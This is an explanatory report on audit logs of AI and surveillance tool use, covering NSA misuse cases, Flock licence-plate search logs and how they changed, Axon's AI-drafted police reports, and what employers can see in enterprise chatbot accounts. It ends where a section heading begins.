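# Audit Logs of AI Use: Accountability and Control

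## What a log of AI use records and who can read it

An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions on a system, kept so that those actions can be checked later. Hospitals log who opens a patient's file, and banks log who moves money. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now log who asked a chatbot or a police search tool for something, when, and often in which words. The operator is the person whose actions are logged, someone who uses the system in a job, such as a police officer, a clerk or a soldier. The log holder stores the record and decides who may read it. This may be the operator's employer or the supplier (the company that provides the AI system), and sometimes each holds a copy.

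A log of AI use can expose an employee who spies on a former girlfriend, and can show an employer which member of staff spoke to a journalist. Both happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, well before chatbots arrived.

### Two older cases at the NSA

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA about deliberate misuse of its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied with 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. Most involved a spouse or a lover. One man put his foreign girlfriend's phone number under surveillance for about a month to learn whether her contacts might get him into trouble. A woman who found an unfamiliar foreign number in her husband's phone put it under surveillance too, and the system collected her husband's calls.

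Although the NSA could audit searches in these systems, audits caught only four of the twelve cases. Five came out because the person confessed or took a polygraph (a lie-detector test). A compliance office reported one, and another came out because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls. He had been targeting women's phone numbers for about five years. The letter does not explain how the agency discovered the last case.

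Reading the logs could expose misuse quickly. A serviceman searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a review found the searches four days later. By contrast, an employee who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 told the agency in 2011, when he had a polygraph coming up. The system had blocked part of what he tried because he also entered his own home number and the rules protect Americans, but the letter mentions no follow-up before he reported himself.

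Audits caught four of the twelve people, and all four received penalties, ranging from a written reprimand to a cut in rank and two months on half pay. Seven of the other eight retired or resigned before discipline took effect. Early detection may explain part of that difference, but three of the four caught by audits were in the military, where resigning is harder. The twelve are only the cases that came to light, and nobody knows how many searches went unreviewed.

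Self-reporting still mattered after 2013. *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes a 2021 inspector general's report on searches for Americans' communications. The NSA had still not finished a system to prevent improper searches. Of the two breaches from early 2019 that the report highlighted, an analyst reported one and an auditor caught the other while reviewing past searches. In a later incident, an analyst looked up two people whom the analyst had met through an online dating service.

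In 2017 the NSA used its printing records for a different purpose, to help find the source of a leak. That May a news outlet, The Intercept, showed the agency a copy of a Top Secret report and asked about it. FBI agent Garrick (2017) described the investigation in *Criminal Complaint*. The pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report. The agency then searched their desk computers and found email contact with the outlet on only one, that of Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor in Georgia. On 3 June, two days after the FBI learned of the leak, Winner admitted to agents that she had printed the report and mailed it to the outlet. She pleaded guilty the following year.

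Winner's email was harmless. *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) explains that she sent it from a private Gmail account in March, more than a month before the report existed, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast. Fortune (2017) judged the traces on her work computer a far bigger giveaway than the printer's tracking dots, faint marks that link a page to a machine. But the print log alone left six suspects. The email reduced them to one, and if another suspect had sent a similar request, the records would have pointed to both.

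### The parts of an entry

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal computer systems. Its list for log entries, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces, has six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever took part. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, a reference page on a related standard, quotes an older wording of the aim, which is that it should be possible to trace actions to individual users "so they can be held accountable for their actions". Linking a logged action to a named person or account is called attribution, and it is less reliable when colleagues share a password.

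The most important parts of a log entry for AI use are identity, time, content or metadata, result and stated reason. Content is what the operator typed and what the system answered. Metadata is who used which tool, when and how much. The stated reason is the purpose the operator gives for the query, and the NIST list does not include it. Here is an invented entry for a clerk at an insurance company.

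| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Account j.lind, claims department |
| Time | Thursday 12 March 2026, 16:42:07 |
| Metadata | Company chatbot, office laptop; 29 words in, 164 words out |
| Content | "My manager has ignored two complaints about mis-sold policies. Could I lose my job if I told the regulator? Draft an email to them, but leave my name out." |
| Result | Chatbot answered and wrote one draft |
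| Stated reason | "Customer correspondence", from a menu |

Without its content, the entry shows only that a clerk briefly used the company chatbot on a Thursday afternoon. The content identifies a possible whistleblower who has not yet told anyone anything. The stated reason is false, but a reader would learn that only by comparing it with the prompt.

A prosecution that began in 2026 shows the same difference with printers. According to the FBI, Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a government contractor, pasted screenshots of a Top Secret report into a Word file with the default name "Document1" and printed it. Printer logs typically hold file names, sizes and times, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out, and an auditor might have passed over that name. But this employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule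 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) wrote that the copies showed a screenshot missing one of the report's four bullet points, and that three days later a Washington Post article quoted the other three. Johnson cited this match in asking a court for permission to search the home and devices of one of the reporters who wrote the article. These are the government's allegations. A grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones on 22 January 2026, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026) lists five counts of transmitting national defence information.

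### Why prompts give more away

A file log shows that somebody opened or printed a document, and a web log shows which pages a computer fetched, but readers have to guess at the purpose. Search terms give a better idea of it. One of the NSA's twelve typed his own name into a surveillance system, and later told investigators that he wanted to see whether anyone was discussing his travel. A chatbot user would probably have typed that explanation too, because more background tends to bring a better answer. So prompts contain questions, half-finished drafts and doubts, often written before the user has decided anything.

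Investigators already want this kind of material. In the Winner case, the FBI applied for a warrant to look for evidence of the computer user's "state of mind", search terms, and anti-government statements that might point to a motive. Agents had to go to her house and look for her devices. If she had discussed her thoughts with a chatbot, her employer or the chatbot's supplier might already have had a record of some of them, sorted by account and minute.

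Employers could read work email long before they could read AI logs, so the difference is one of degree, although the author of an email chose to send it to someone. A prompt is also poor evidence of intent. People test the system, write fiction, paste in other people's words and ask on behalf of friends, and the log entry can look the same in each case.

### The case for logging

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented bank to argue for keeping such logs. The bank's chatbot, which runs on a large language model, advises a customer on mortgages. The customer follows the advice, and the bank's own underwriters then judge the product unsuitable. When the complaint reaches the compliance team months later, the team needs to know which version of the model was live, which instructions it ran on and who approved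 it. In many real organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, build logs and email threads. Nobody can hold a person responsible for a decision that left no record, and the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems for much the same reason.

They propose a log that also names the managers. It would record each approval, exception and sign-off, with the reason for it, alongside the technical events. For conversations, they favour metadata, hashes (short codes computed from a text, which change if the text changes) and redacted summaries, with fuller logs under stricter access. That would keep most people's words out of view, but it could also leave victims without evidence. The customer in their example may be unable to show what the chatbot said unless somebody kept the words.

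The other common argument is that logs deter misuse because people behave better when they know their actions leave a record. The evidence for this is thin. The serviceman at the NSA ran his six searches on his first day, in a system whose logs auditors reviewed. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether the availability of audits changes behaviour.

### The case against

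Record-keeping seems to change behaviour, though in more than one direction. *Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Twenty-two per cent said that staff changed how they worked after record-keeping began. Some staff became more careful with customers' details. Others, one respondent wrote, "became depressed and less focused", and 23 respondents had seen staff resist or evade the records. One described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

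The survey also bears on function creep, the use of records for purposes other than the one they were collected for. When asked why their organisations kept records, 74% of respondents named the system's performance, and 47% named monitoring or improving staff performance. Only 18% regarded re-use as a concern. Some of the 47% may have wanted staff records from the beginning, which would not be function creep. Still, the figure shows that records of a system can easily serve as records of the people who work with it.

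The respondents came from an online panel, mostly had five years' experience or less, and were often describing their colleagues. Of the 58 who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. The survey was not specifically about chatbots, so self-censorship in prompts is an inference from it, though a small one. The clerk in the invented entry would have been very unlikely to type that question if a manager had been reading along, and would then have learned less about the risks of going to the regulator.

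Chappidi and colleagues also worry about whose activity the logs expose, and to whom. Regulators and the public want records of what an organisation does, but the organisation holds these records, and they also show what its employees and customers do. The invented entry records the clerk's doubts, but the manager who ignored two complaints appears only in the clerk's words. The researchers expect the burden to fall hardest on people in low-paid or precarious work.

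The two camps propose fairly similar remedies. Ojewale and colleagues write that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers or users, and they would record every export from the log. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of these records for monitoring staff, but do not ask anyone to stop keeping them. It is unclear whether such limits would hold if someone with power over the log holder wanted to read the log.

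### Four questions for any log

Whether a particular log mainly protects people or mainly controls them depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What goes into it? Metadata alone gives away far less than content. The retention period, which is how long the holder keeps an entry before deleting it, matters too. Under zero data retention the supplier does not store prompts and answers after processing them.
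2. Whose name is on it? Some logs carry full names. Others use pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes that someone can still turn back into names. A log may name only the operators, or also the people who gave them their orders and approved the tool.
3. Who can read it or change it? The list may include a manager, the supplier, the police with a court order, and the technicians who run the system. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable, which helps only if someone runs the check.
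4. Who checks the reader? Somebody other than the log holder has to be able to see how the holder uses the log, and to do something about it.

The NSA's auditors, compliance office and inspector general all worked inside the agency. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was outside it, and its members may read classified material. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board played a major role in exposing violations of Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies and then search them. The FBI has admitted to improperly searching those messages for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. By April 2026, the board had one member left.

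## Police AI tools: Flock's search logs and Axon's report drafts

Far more outsiders read the records of police searches in Flock Safety's system than read those of NSA searches, at least until December 2025. Flock, based in Atlanta, sells police departments roadside cameras that use AI to read licence plates, and lets the departments search one another's cameras. Each search left an entry in the log of every department whose cameras it covered, sometimes thousands of departments. Public-records laws required many departments to release their logs, so reporters, campaigners and occasionally the drivers themselves could see what officers had typed.

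### What a search leaves behind

Flock's cameras photograph every passing car, and software reads the plate and notes the make, model and colour. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that the network has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month for about 140,000 active users. An officer doesn't need a warrant to enter a plate number and see where and when cameras recorded the car. The officer can also search by description, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers, or ask for an alert whenever a particular car passes. Police have also searched for people by description, and the security writer Bruce Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) relays examples such as "person on skateboard".

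The website Have I Been Flocked, which campaigns against Flock, collects the search logs that police release. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, by the site's founder, Cris van Pelt (2025), reproduces the 13 column headings of a log from before the change. They include the officer's name, the agency, the plate, the reason, a case number, the time, and the number of networks and cameras searched. A network is one customer's set of cameras. In one entry, from October 2024, the Houston police searched back over a week across 5,888 networks, with "INV" as the reason and the case number left blank.

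The log's columns show what the officer searched for but not what the cameras returned, so a reader has to find the results elsewhere.

The officer's own department had a copy of each log entry, and the departments whose cameras were searched had another in what Flock calls the network log. Some departments also published a less detailed version on a public web page called the transparency portal. In June 2025 Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, promised that each search and its reason would stay permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched.

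### What the released logs revealed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public-records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches that more than 3,900 agencies ran from December 2024 to October 2025. EFF (2025) found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with political protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of them. Around the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration in June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, searched 425 networks, apparently for any red vehicle on the road in a certain period. Delaware's state police ran nine searches connected with an animal rights group.

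Officers often gave only the word "protest" as their reason for a search. That doesn't prove that the police were spying on protesters. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that somebody planned to cause harm during protests, and EFF accepts that other searches may have concerned real crimes. Flock Safety calls such findings isolated instances among millions of searches, and hundreds of searches in 12 million is indeed less than one in 10,000. But EFF could count only the searches in which officers mentioned a protest. About 20% of the searches, or some 2.4 million, gave vague reasons such as "investigation" or "query", and nobody outside the police can tell what those were for.

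The best-known entry came from Texas. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office had searched for a woman it suspected of managing her own abortion. Flock called the reporting misleading and said her family had reported her missing, as EFF recounted at the time. EFF (2025) later reported in a year-end review that the search covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks. 404 Media then compared the official account with the police reports, which mention no concern from her family. They record concern only from her partner, whom the site describes as abusive and who told police about an abortion that had happened weeks earlier. The log entry started the dispute, but 404 Media needed the police reports to test the police's explanation.

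The logs also showed local police searching on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had no formal agreement with Flock, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. In July 2025 the police in Berkeley, California, audited their own data and found that outside agencies had searched it with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection), according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). A month later an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to Illinois data. In an email to California agencies, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged that data from some communities in the state had been shared with other states, and listed the settings that now prevent this.

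Some of the searches in the logs were official practice. The school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. EFF calculated that these were more than half of all their searches. The schools defended the practice as protection against fraud. The searches broke no rules, so a review that looked only for rule-breaking would have passed them all.

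### Officers who left a trail

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing licence-plate readers. Forty-six of them used Flock, a figure that other reports round to "nearly 50". In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

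The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, used Flock to look up the license plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. His department logged every search, but he was in charge of the department. Bakely searched her home for hidden cameras and asked mechanics to check her car for trackers. In July 2024 the chief told her by text message that he had used Flock, and claimed it was a single lapse. She later found the other searches on Have I Been Flocked. A judge denied her request for a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

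*Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (Kilmer, 2026) describes another case discovered by someone outside the police, this time in Milwaukee. A person entered their own plate on a website that publishes network logs and found that one officer had searched for it 55 times in two months. After they complained, investigators found that the officer had also searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times. He had typed "investigation" every time. Prosecutors charged him with misconduct in public office.

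Other departments found the misuse themselves. In April 2026 Flock released Audit Assistance, an optional feature that checks searches for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one car. When the police in Shively, Kentucky, switched it on, it immediately flagged searches for two vehicles linked to the mother of an officer's child. WDRB (2026), a Louisville television station, reports 2,048 such searches since 1 January, all logged as a drug investigation. They continued until at least 6 May. The department had been auditing its searches every 90 days, so unless it skipped an audit, at least one took place during that period and failed to catch them.

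The largest group of dismissals for which a department has published its own account was in Savannah, Georgia. A review that included Audit Assistance found searches with no apparent police purpose, and the Savannah Police Department opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. It fired four officers and two civilian employees. Some of the searches were about acquaintances and relatives, and one officer had given staff of another agency access to the system. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Four Former Savannah Police Department Employees* (2026) reports that agents arrested three of the officers and one of the civilians on 21 August. The charges are unproven, but the department had already concluded that all six broke its rules. It now audits searches every week.

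Langley has cited such cases as evidence that the safeguards work. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, told the Post that without Flock the officers would have escaped discipline. That is partly true, since an officer who watched a woman's house from an unmarked car would leave no log. But Flock also made it possible to follow her from a desk. No one knows how many officers have escaped notice, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) points out that Flock's tools could therefore be catching 95% of offenders or 5%.

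The people who check for misuse may misuse the system themselves. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective investigated a colleague for misusing Flock. Prosecutors have since charged the investigator with misconduct after a separate inquiry into the investigator's own use of it. Robles (2026), in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*, reported that in September 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley criticised makers of plate readers for relying on police departments to police themselves.

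Officers can also lose their jobs over logged searches when the harm is less clear. Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by a law firm that is suing over these cameras, lists 197 incidents of many kinds. Police in Fayetteville, Georgia, fired three officers who had allegedly looked up themselves, friends or family members. An officer in Palos Park, Illinois, lost access for allegedly searching for his own cars. A detective in Milton lost his job after running his wife's plate seven times. His lawyer says it was a medical emergency, according to *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, an advocacy site that opposes the cameras. The log would look the same whether he was afraid for her or stalking her. To be fair, a department has to ask why an officer ran a search, and an officer whose chief wants him gone has reason to worry about who conducts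 that inquiry.

### How Flock changed the log

Van Pelt's *The Burden of Compliance Shouldn't Stand in the Way of Public Safety* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Flock let departments remove reasons and case numbers from their public portals. In December Chris Colwell, a Flock vice-president, wrote to customers that network logs would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the typed reason. That month Flock also began requiring officers to choose an offence from a menu, adapted from the FBI's crime categories, before searching.

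| Copy of the log | Who reads it | Before the changes | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's own log | The department of the officer who searched | Officer, plate, reason, case number | The same, plus an offence from the menu |
| Network log | Every department whose cameras the search covered | Officer, plate, reason, case number | Offence from the menu and often a typed explanation, but no officer, plate or vehicle description |
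| Public portal | Anyone, if the department has one | A code for each officer, time, reason, case number | Time and a code for each search. Departments may hide the reason and case number |

A network log from Prescott, Arizona, for the first half of 2026 still includes typed reasons for about three-quarters of the searches.

Colwell gave two reasons for the cuts, active investigations and officer safety. The concern about investigations is serious. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that a few departments had released logs without blacking out the plates. Since each network log held other departments' searches, one department's mistake could expose investigations across the country. The site Have I Been Flocked then made 2.3 million plates searchable. A woman can use such a site to learn that her former boyfriend, a policeman,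 is following her, but a murder suspect can also use it to learn that detectives are looking for his car. In one Houston entry, an officer had included a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history.

There is less evidence for the danger to officers. A police intelligence centre near Houston warned that people might use the site to retaliate against police, but 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* notes that the centre offered no evidence. The centre advised officers to be vague about their reasons for searches. Officers who followed this advice made the log less useful to internal auditors as well as to the public.

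Critics reply that Flock could have solved the problem without hiding information from its own customers. Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2025) suggests limiting the length of the text fields, so that nobody can paste in a whole report, and blacking out sensitive details before release. Blacking out details would depend on the same clerks who had already failed. A better compromise might have been to replace each officer and each plate in the network log with a code that stayed the same, so that another department could still see that one person had searched for one car 55 times. But such codes may not hide identities. The public portals used to carry a code for each officer, and van Pelt says that his site could work out who the officers were. Flock and the police then removed the codes.

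In the Milwaukee case, the alleged victim found the searches because a network log included the plate and the officer's name. Kilmer notes that the same conduct would stay hidden from outsiders today. The officer's own department could still see it if it looked.

Flock had also advertised its logs as "immutable" and "tamper-proof". Removing fields is hard to reconcile with either claim, particularly as van Pelt says the change appeared to affect existing records too. Van Pelt (2026), in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, also compared daily downloads from two public portals and found that roughly 3 to 7% of the entries that should have matched were different the next day. In one case, a search logged at 8:37 p.m. disappeared and one logged at 8:26 p.m. appeared in its place. Each comparison covered only about 100 entries. Van Pelt acknowledges that the cause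 may be a database spread over several machines that do not always respond, and nobody has confirmed the same fault in the network logs. A changed time can matter because an auditor may use it to check whether an officer was on duty.

Flock's role as supplier also raises the question of who oversees the company. The site Have I Been Flocked alleges that Flock employees searched live police networks. It says these included 606 searches of the network in Dunwoody, Georgia, under the name "Flock Intelligence" with the identity blacked out. The site considers these searches improper even if the staff were only testing the product.

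### Why a stated reason proves little

Usually nothing stops an officer from entering a false reason for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that officers gave one of three reasons ("cj", "stolen" or "inv") for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In June 2025, Flock began to block certain words, such as those related to abortion in states that restrict abortion-related searches. According to the ACLU, officers then found that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through.

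The menu makes entries tidier. Larson Newspapers' *594 agencies run 3.8M searches of Prescott PD's ALPRs* found that only 32 of 3.83 million searches left the offence category blank. But the menu also lets officers without a legitimate reason choose a plausible one. The officer in Shively had chosen a drug investigation as his reason. In Menasha, Wisconsin, according to a criminal complaint, an officer labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. An affidavit says that he wanted to know whether she had gone to an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

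Honest officers can also log misleading reasons for their searches. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, labeled one search "Employment Background", which looked like an abuse to EFF. The chief explained that a background check had revealed a possible violation of a protective order, and called the label a poor choice of words.

A case number is better because someone else can check it against a file. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that requiring one would make lying harder and detection easier, in a department that cares enough to check. EFF is more sceptical, since an officer can enter the number of a real case that has nothing to do with the car. Both are right, because the number helps only if someone checks it, and the department whose cameras were searched usually can't. Nearly half of the searches in Prescott's network log had no case number, and the log replaced some of the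 other case numbers with asterisks.

An auditor has to start from facts that an officer cannot alter by typing, rather than from the reason entered for a search. The officer in Shively was caught because he had searched for the same two cars more than 2,000 times. Hours of duty, friendships and family ties may give similar clues. The entered reason can help an honest officer explain a search afterwards, and a false one can show that the officer knew the search was wrong.

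### How long a full review would take

Many departments have promised to audit searches of their cameras, and the Post reports that 13 states require police to audit officers' use of plate readers. Van Pelt estimates that a small town that shares its cameras nationally and promises to review every search would have about 150,000 entries to check each week. Prescott's log supports this estimate, with 3,830,002 searches in the first six months of 2026, or about 148,000 a week.

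Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each entry:

150,000 searches × 1 minute = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours a week

Reviewing every search of Prescott's camera network over those six months, at one minute each, would take more than 62 people working 40-hour weeks. A minute is enough to read an entry and perhaps notice text such as "la la la la", but not to call the police in Dallas, who ran 306,876 of the searches, and ask about one of them.

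The burden also multiplies because every department that shares its cameras receives its own copy. If 5,888 departments each spent one minute on that Houston search, the total would be 98 hours.

Reviewing searches by a department's own officers is much easier. Prescott's officers ran 8,778 searches in the same period, about 340 a week, which would take less than six hours a week to review at one minute each. So a small department has little excuse for not reading its own log. But the officers' employer then does the review, and it may be embarrassed by what it finds. In Braselton, the person in charge was the offender. Reviewers also need enough time. The Institute for Justice (2026) says of Norfolk that nobody can review the records effectively when the people assigned to it are understaffed.

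Outsiders can sample entries or use software to flag unusual ones. Since December 2025, however, the network log has not identified officers or plates, so software cannot use it to count searches by either.

### The changes of August 2026

Shortly after the Post's investigation, Flock announced new rules in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). All police customers must adopt Audit Assistance by the end of 2026; more than a third had already done so by choice. The system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews the searches. Every search will need a case code except emergency searches, which Flock will flag for review. Departments can also limit outsiders' searches to certain offences, for instance allowing searches for stolen cars but not for immigration enforcement.

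Flock also cut its default retention period for camera data, which records drivers' movements, from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current period, and any customer can choose another. The change does not apply to the log of officers' searches. A shorter period limits what a stalker can look up, which an audit after the search cannot do.

Langley used to say that it was not Flock's job to police the police. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) notes that he now agrees with EFF and the ACLU that searches should require a case number. EFF also wants police to get a warrant from a judge before they search historical plate data, so that someone outside the police would review the search before it happened. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and vendors, told the Post that a warrant requirement could delay officers facing an active threat.

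The ACLU called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction, but said most of the other changes repeated measures that had failed. It wants an independent test of Audit Assistance. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, was milder, telling the Associated Press that the changes were "better than the opposite" (Rankin and Lauer 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Chuck Wexler, who heads a research group on policing, expected more from departments' own policies than from the company.

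In the announcement, Langley does not offer to restore officers' names and plates to the network log. The new tools alert administrators in the officer's own department. They should catch more people like the officer in Shively, but they would do little about a chief who ignores the alerts.

### Axon's Draft One

Flock's logs record an officer's search but not its results. Records of AI-written police reports lacked the text the AI had generated. In the Texas abortion case, 404 Media found that police had used AI to write a report about their Flock searches.

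The best-known AI tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes the Taser and many police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it.

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One that drew on police records and Axon's own manuals. Its main finding was that the system did not keep the original draft. Once the officer copied the text into the department's records and closed the window, only the edited version remained. A reader of the report could not tell which sentences the software wrote, which the officer added, and which mistakes the officer failed to correct. Defence lawyers can ask for a draft if it is saved, and EFF quoted an Axon product manager who had told police that the system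 was designed this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for them and for prosecutors.

Axon answered that a person remains in charge. The officer has to review and approve every report and is responsible for what it says, and Axon's logs record when somebody has used the tool. Police also never had to keep every rough version of a report they typed themselves, and the recording survives for anyone who wants to check the facts. But a report typed by hand has one author, while the wording of an AI-drafted report may come from the officer or the software. If a report states that a man "lunged" at an officer, and the officer describes something milder in court, the officer can blame the software for the word, and without the draft neither side can show whether that is true. Running the recording through the software again might produce different wording, so it would not settle the matter.

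California has since required departments to keep the draft under Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A report that AI wrote in whole or in part must disclose this and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the department keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio recordings went into the report. Suppliers may not sell the material or use it for anything other than their work for the police.

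The law protects defendants, who can now request the draft under the usual rules on disclosing evidence, but the department still holds the log. A supervisor could also compare drafts with final reports to see which officers sign the software's text unchanged. That might be a sensible check on careless work, or a new way to rank staff. The statute's one safeguard for officers is that a draft does not count as their own statement, though a lawyer can still use it to show what they changed.

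## What employers can see in staff accounts for ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude

Members of the public can often request a police department's search logs, but normally only a private company itself can see its records of how staff use chatbots. Many employers now give staff accounts on business versions of these systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude Enterprise or Microsoft's Copilot, which runs inside an organisation's own Microsoft account. The employer is the log holder, and the supplier stores most of the data on its behalf.

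Depending on their role, people at the employer can see how many messages each person sends, read AI-written summaries of a team's work, or read the conversations themselves. Employers who log keystrokes collect far more than these accounts show.

### Message counts and rankings

According to OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, owners, administrators and analytics viewers can see usage figures. They can also download a spreadsheet with each employee's name, email address, department and number of messages, broken down by model and tool. The spreadsheet ranks employees across the organisation by messages sent, but contains no message text. In its training material for administrators, OpenAI suggests giving the viewer role to department leads "who are accountable for adoption", so an employee's boss may well have this access.

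Claude's dashboards rank people too. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* lists charts of the top members by chats and the top spenders, and a leaderboard of programmers by lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Owners can also download each person's spending, listed by email address, going back up to 90 days. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can see all these analytics except spending. Companies can use software to fetch similar figures for their own dashboards. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* gives limits of 90 days for each person's activity and 365 days for their costs.

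Employers track AI use partly because heavy users have become expensive. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) describes a dashboard that breaks down each person's consumption by product and model, which OpenAI launched in June amid concern about rising bills. Ranking staff by usage can count against the lightest users if the employer wants people to adopt AI, or the heaviest if it wants to save money. The count alone can't show whether someone who sent 400 messages in a month did good work with them.

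OpenAI also has software that sorts conversations by task type and topic. It is on by default, except in workspaces that keep their data in the EU, where an owner has to turn it on. It shows patterns for the whole organisation or for groups, without names, and its chart of tasks by group leaves out groups with fewer than ten members.

### Reading whole conversations

Employers can get full conversations through what both companies call a compliance API, an interface that lets an employer's software fetch records in bulk. Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* explains that a program with the right key can list every chat in the organisation, then fetch the text, the files the employee uploaded and the documents Claude wrote. Each chat comes with the employee's email address, and the program can also request the chats of one to ten named people. Anthropic says the interface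 is for legal disclosure, preventing data leaks and deleting the data of closed accounts.

Besides chats, the records include sessions in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and in the Claude add-ins for Word, Excel and Outlook, according to the company's *Compliance API FAQ*. The session transcripts include the text of files that Claude read, so an employee who asks for help with one paragraph may put the whole document in the log.

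Few people can authorise this kind of access. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner, who holds the top role in the organisation's account, can turn the API on. Other Owners can create keys for their own part of the organisation, and ordinary administrators can't see the settings page. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* states that only a workspace owner can grant permission to read messages. But anyone who holds a key can read the chats.

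| | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise reading full chats | A workspace owner | The Primary Owner, or an Owner for their own organisation |
| How long chats stay in the account | Indefinitely, unless the employee deletes them or the employer sets a limit of at least 90 days | Indefinitely, unless the employee deletes them or the employer sets a limit of at least 30 days |
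| How long the separate log lasts | 30 days, unless the employer copies it | Six years for the log of actions, which contains no chat text |
| Chats the employee tries to keep private | Chats locked with a PIN are included | Incognito chats are included |

The 90-day minimum comes from OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025). The last row may surprise people most, because an incognito chat in Claude disappears from the employee's history but the employer can still retrieve it for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

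Once an employee deletes a Claude chat, the employer can no longer fetch its text but can still see that the chat existed and when the employee deleted it. However, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises employers who need to keep chats to copy them into their own archive as they arrive, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copy.

Microsoft also keeps the text of Copilot conversations. In *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*, Illingworth quotes the company's privacy page for Copilot, which lists the user's prompt and Copilot's response among the stored data. Administrators can use Microsoft Purview, a records-management tool, to search both and set how long to keep them. Illingworth has to use Copilot for university work, and so never asks it anything personal. Purview can also take in some ChatGPT Enterprise logs, so an employer can look at both suppliers' records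 in one place. Relativity, which lawyers use to sort evidence, is the only outside product OpenAI currently lists as compatible with the text of ChatGPT conversations.

Every request to Claude's compliance API, even one that only reads data, adds an entry to the log. The entry identifies the key and not the person using it. If five people in a security team share one key, the log can't show which of them looked up a colleague.

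### What employers need the records for

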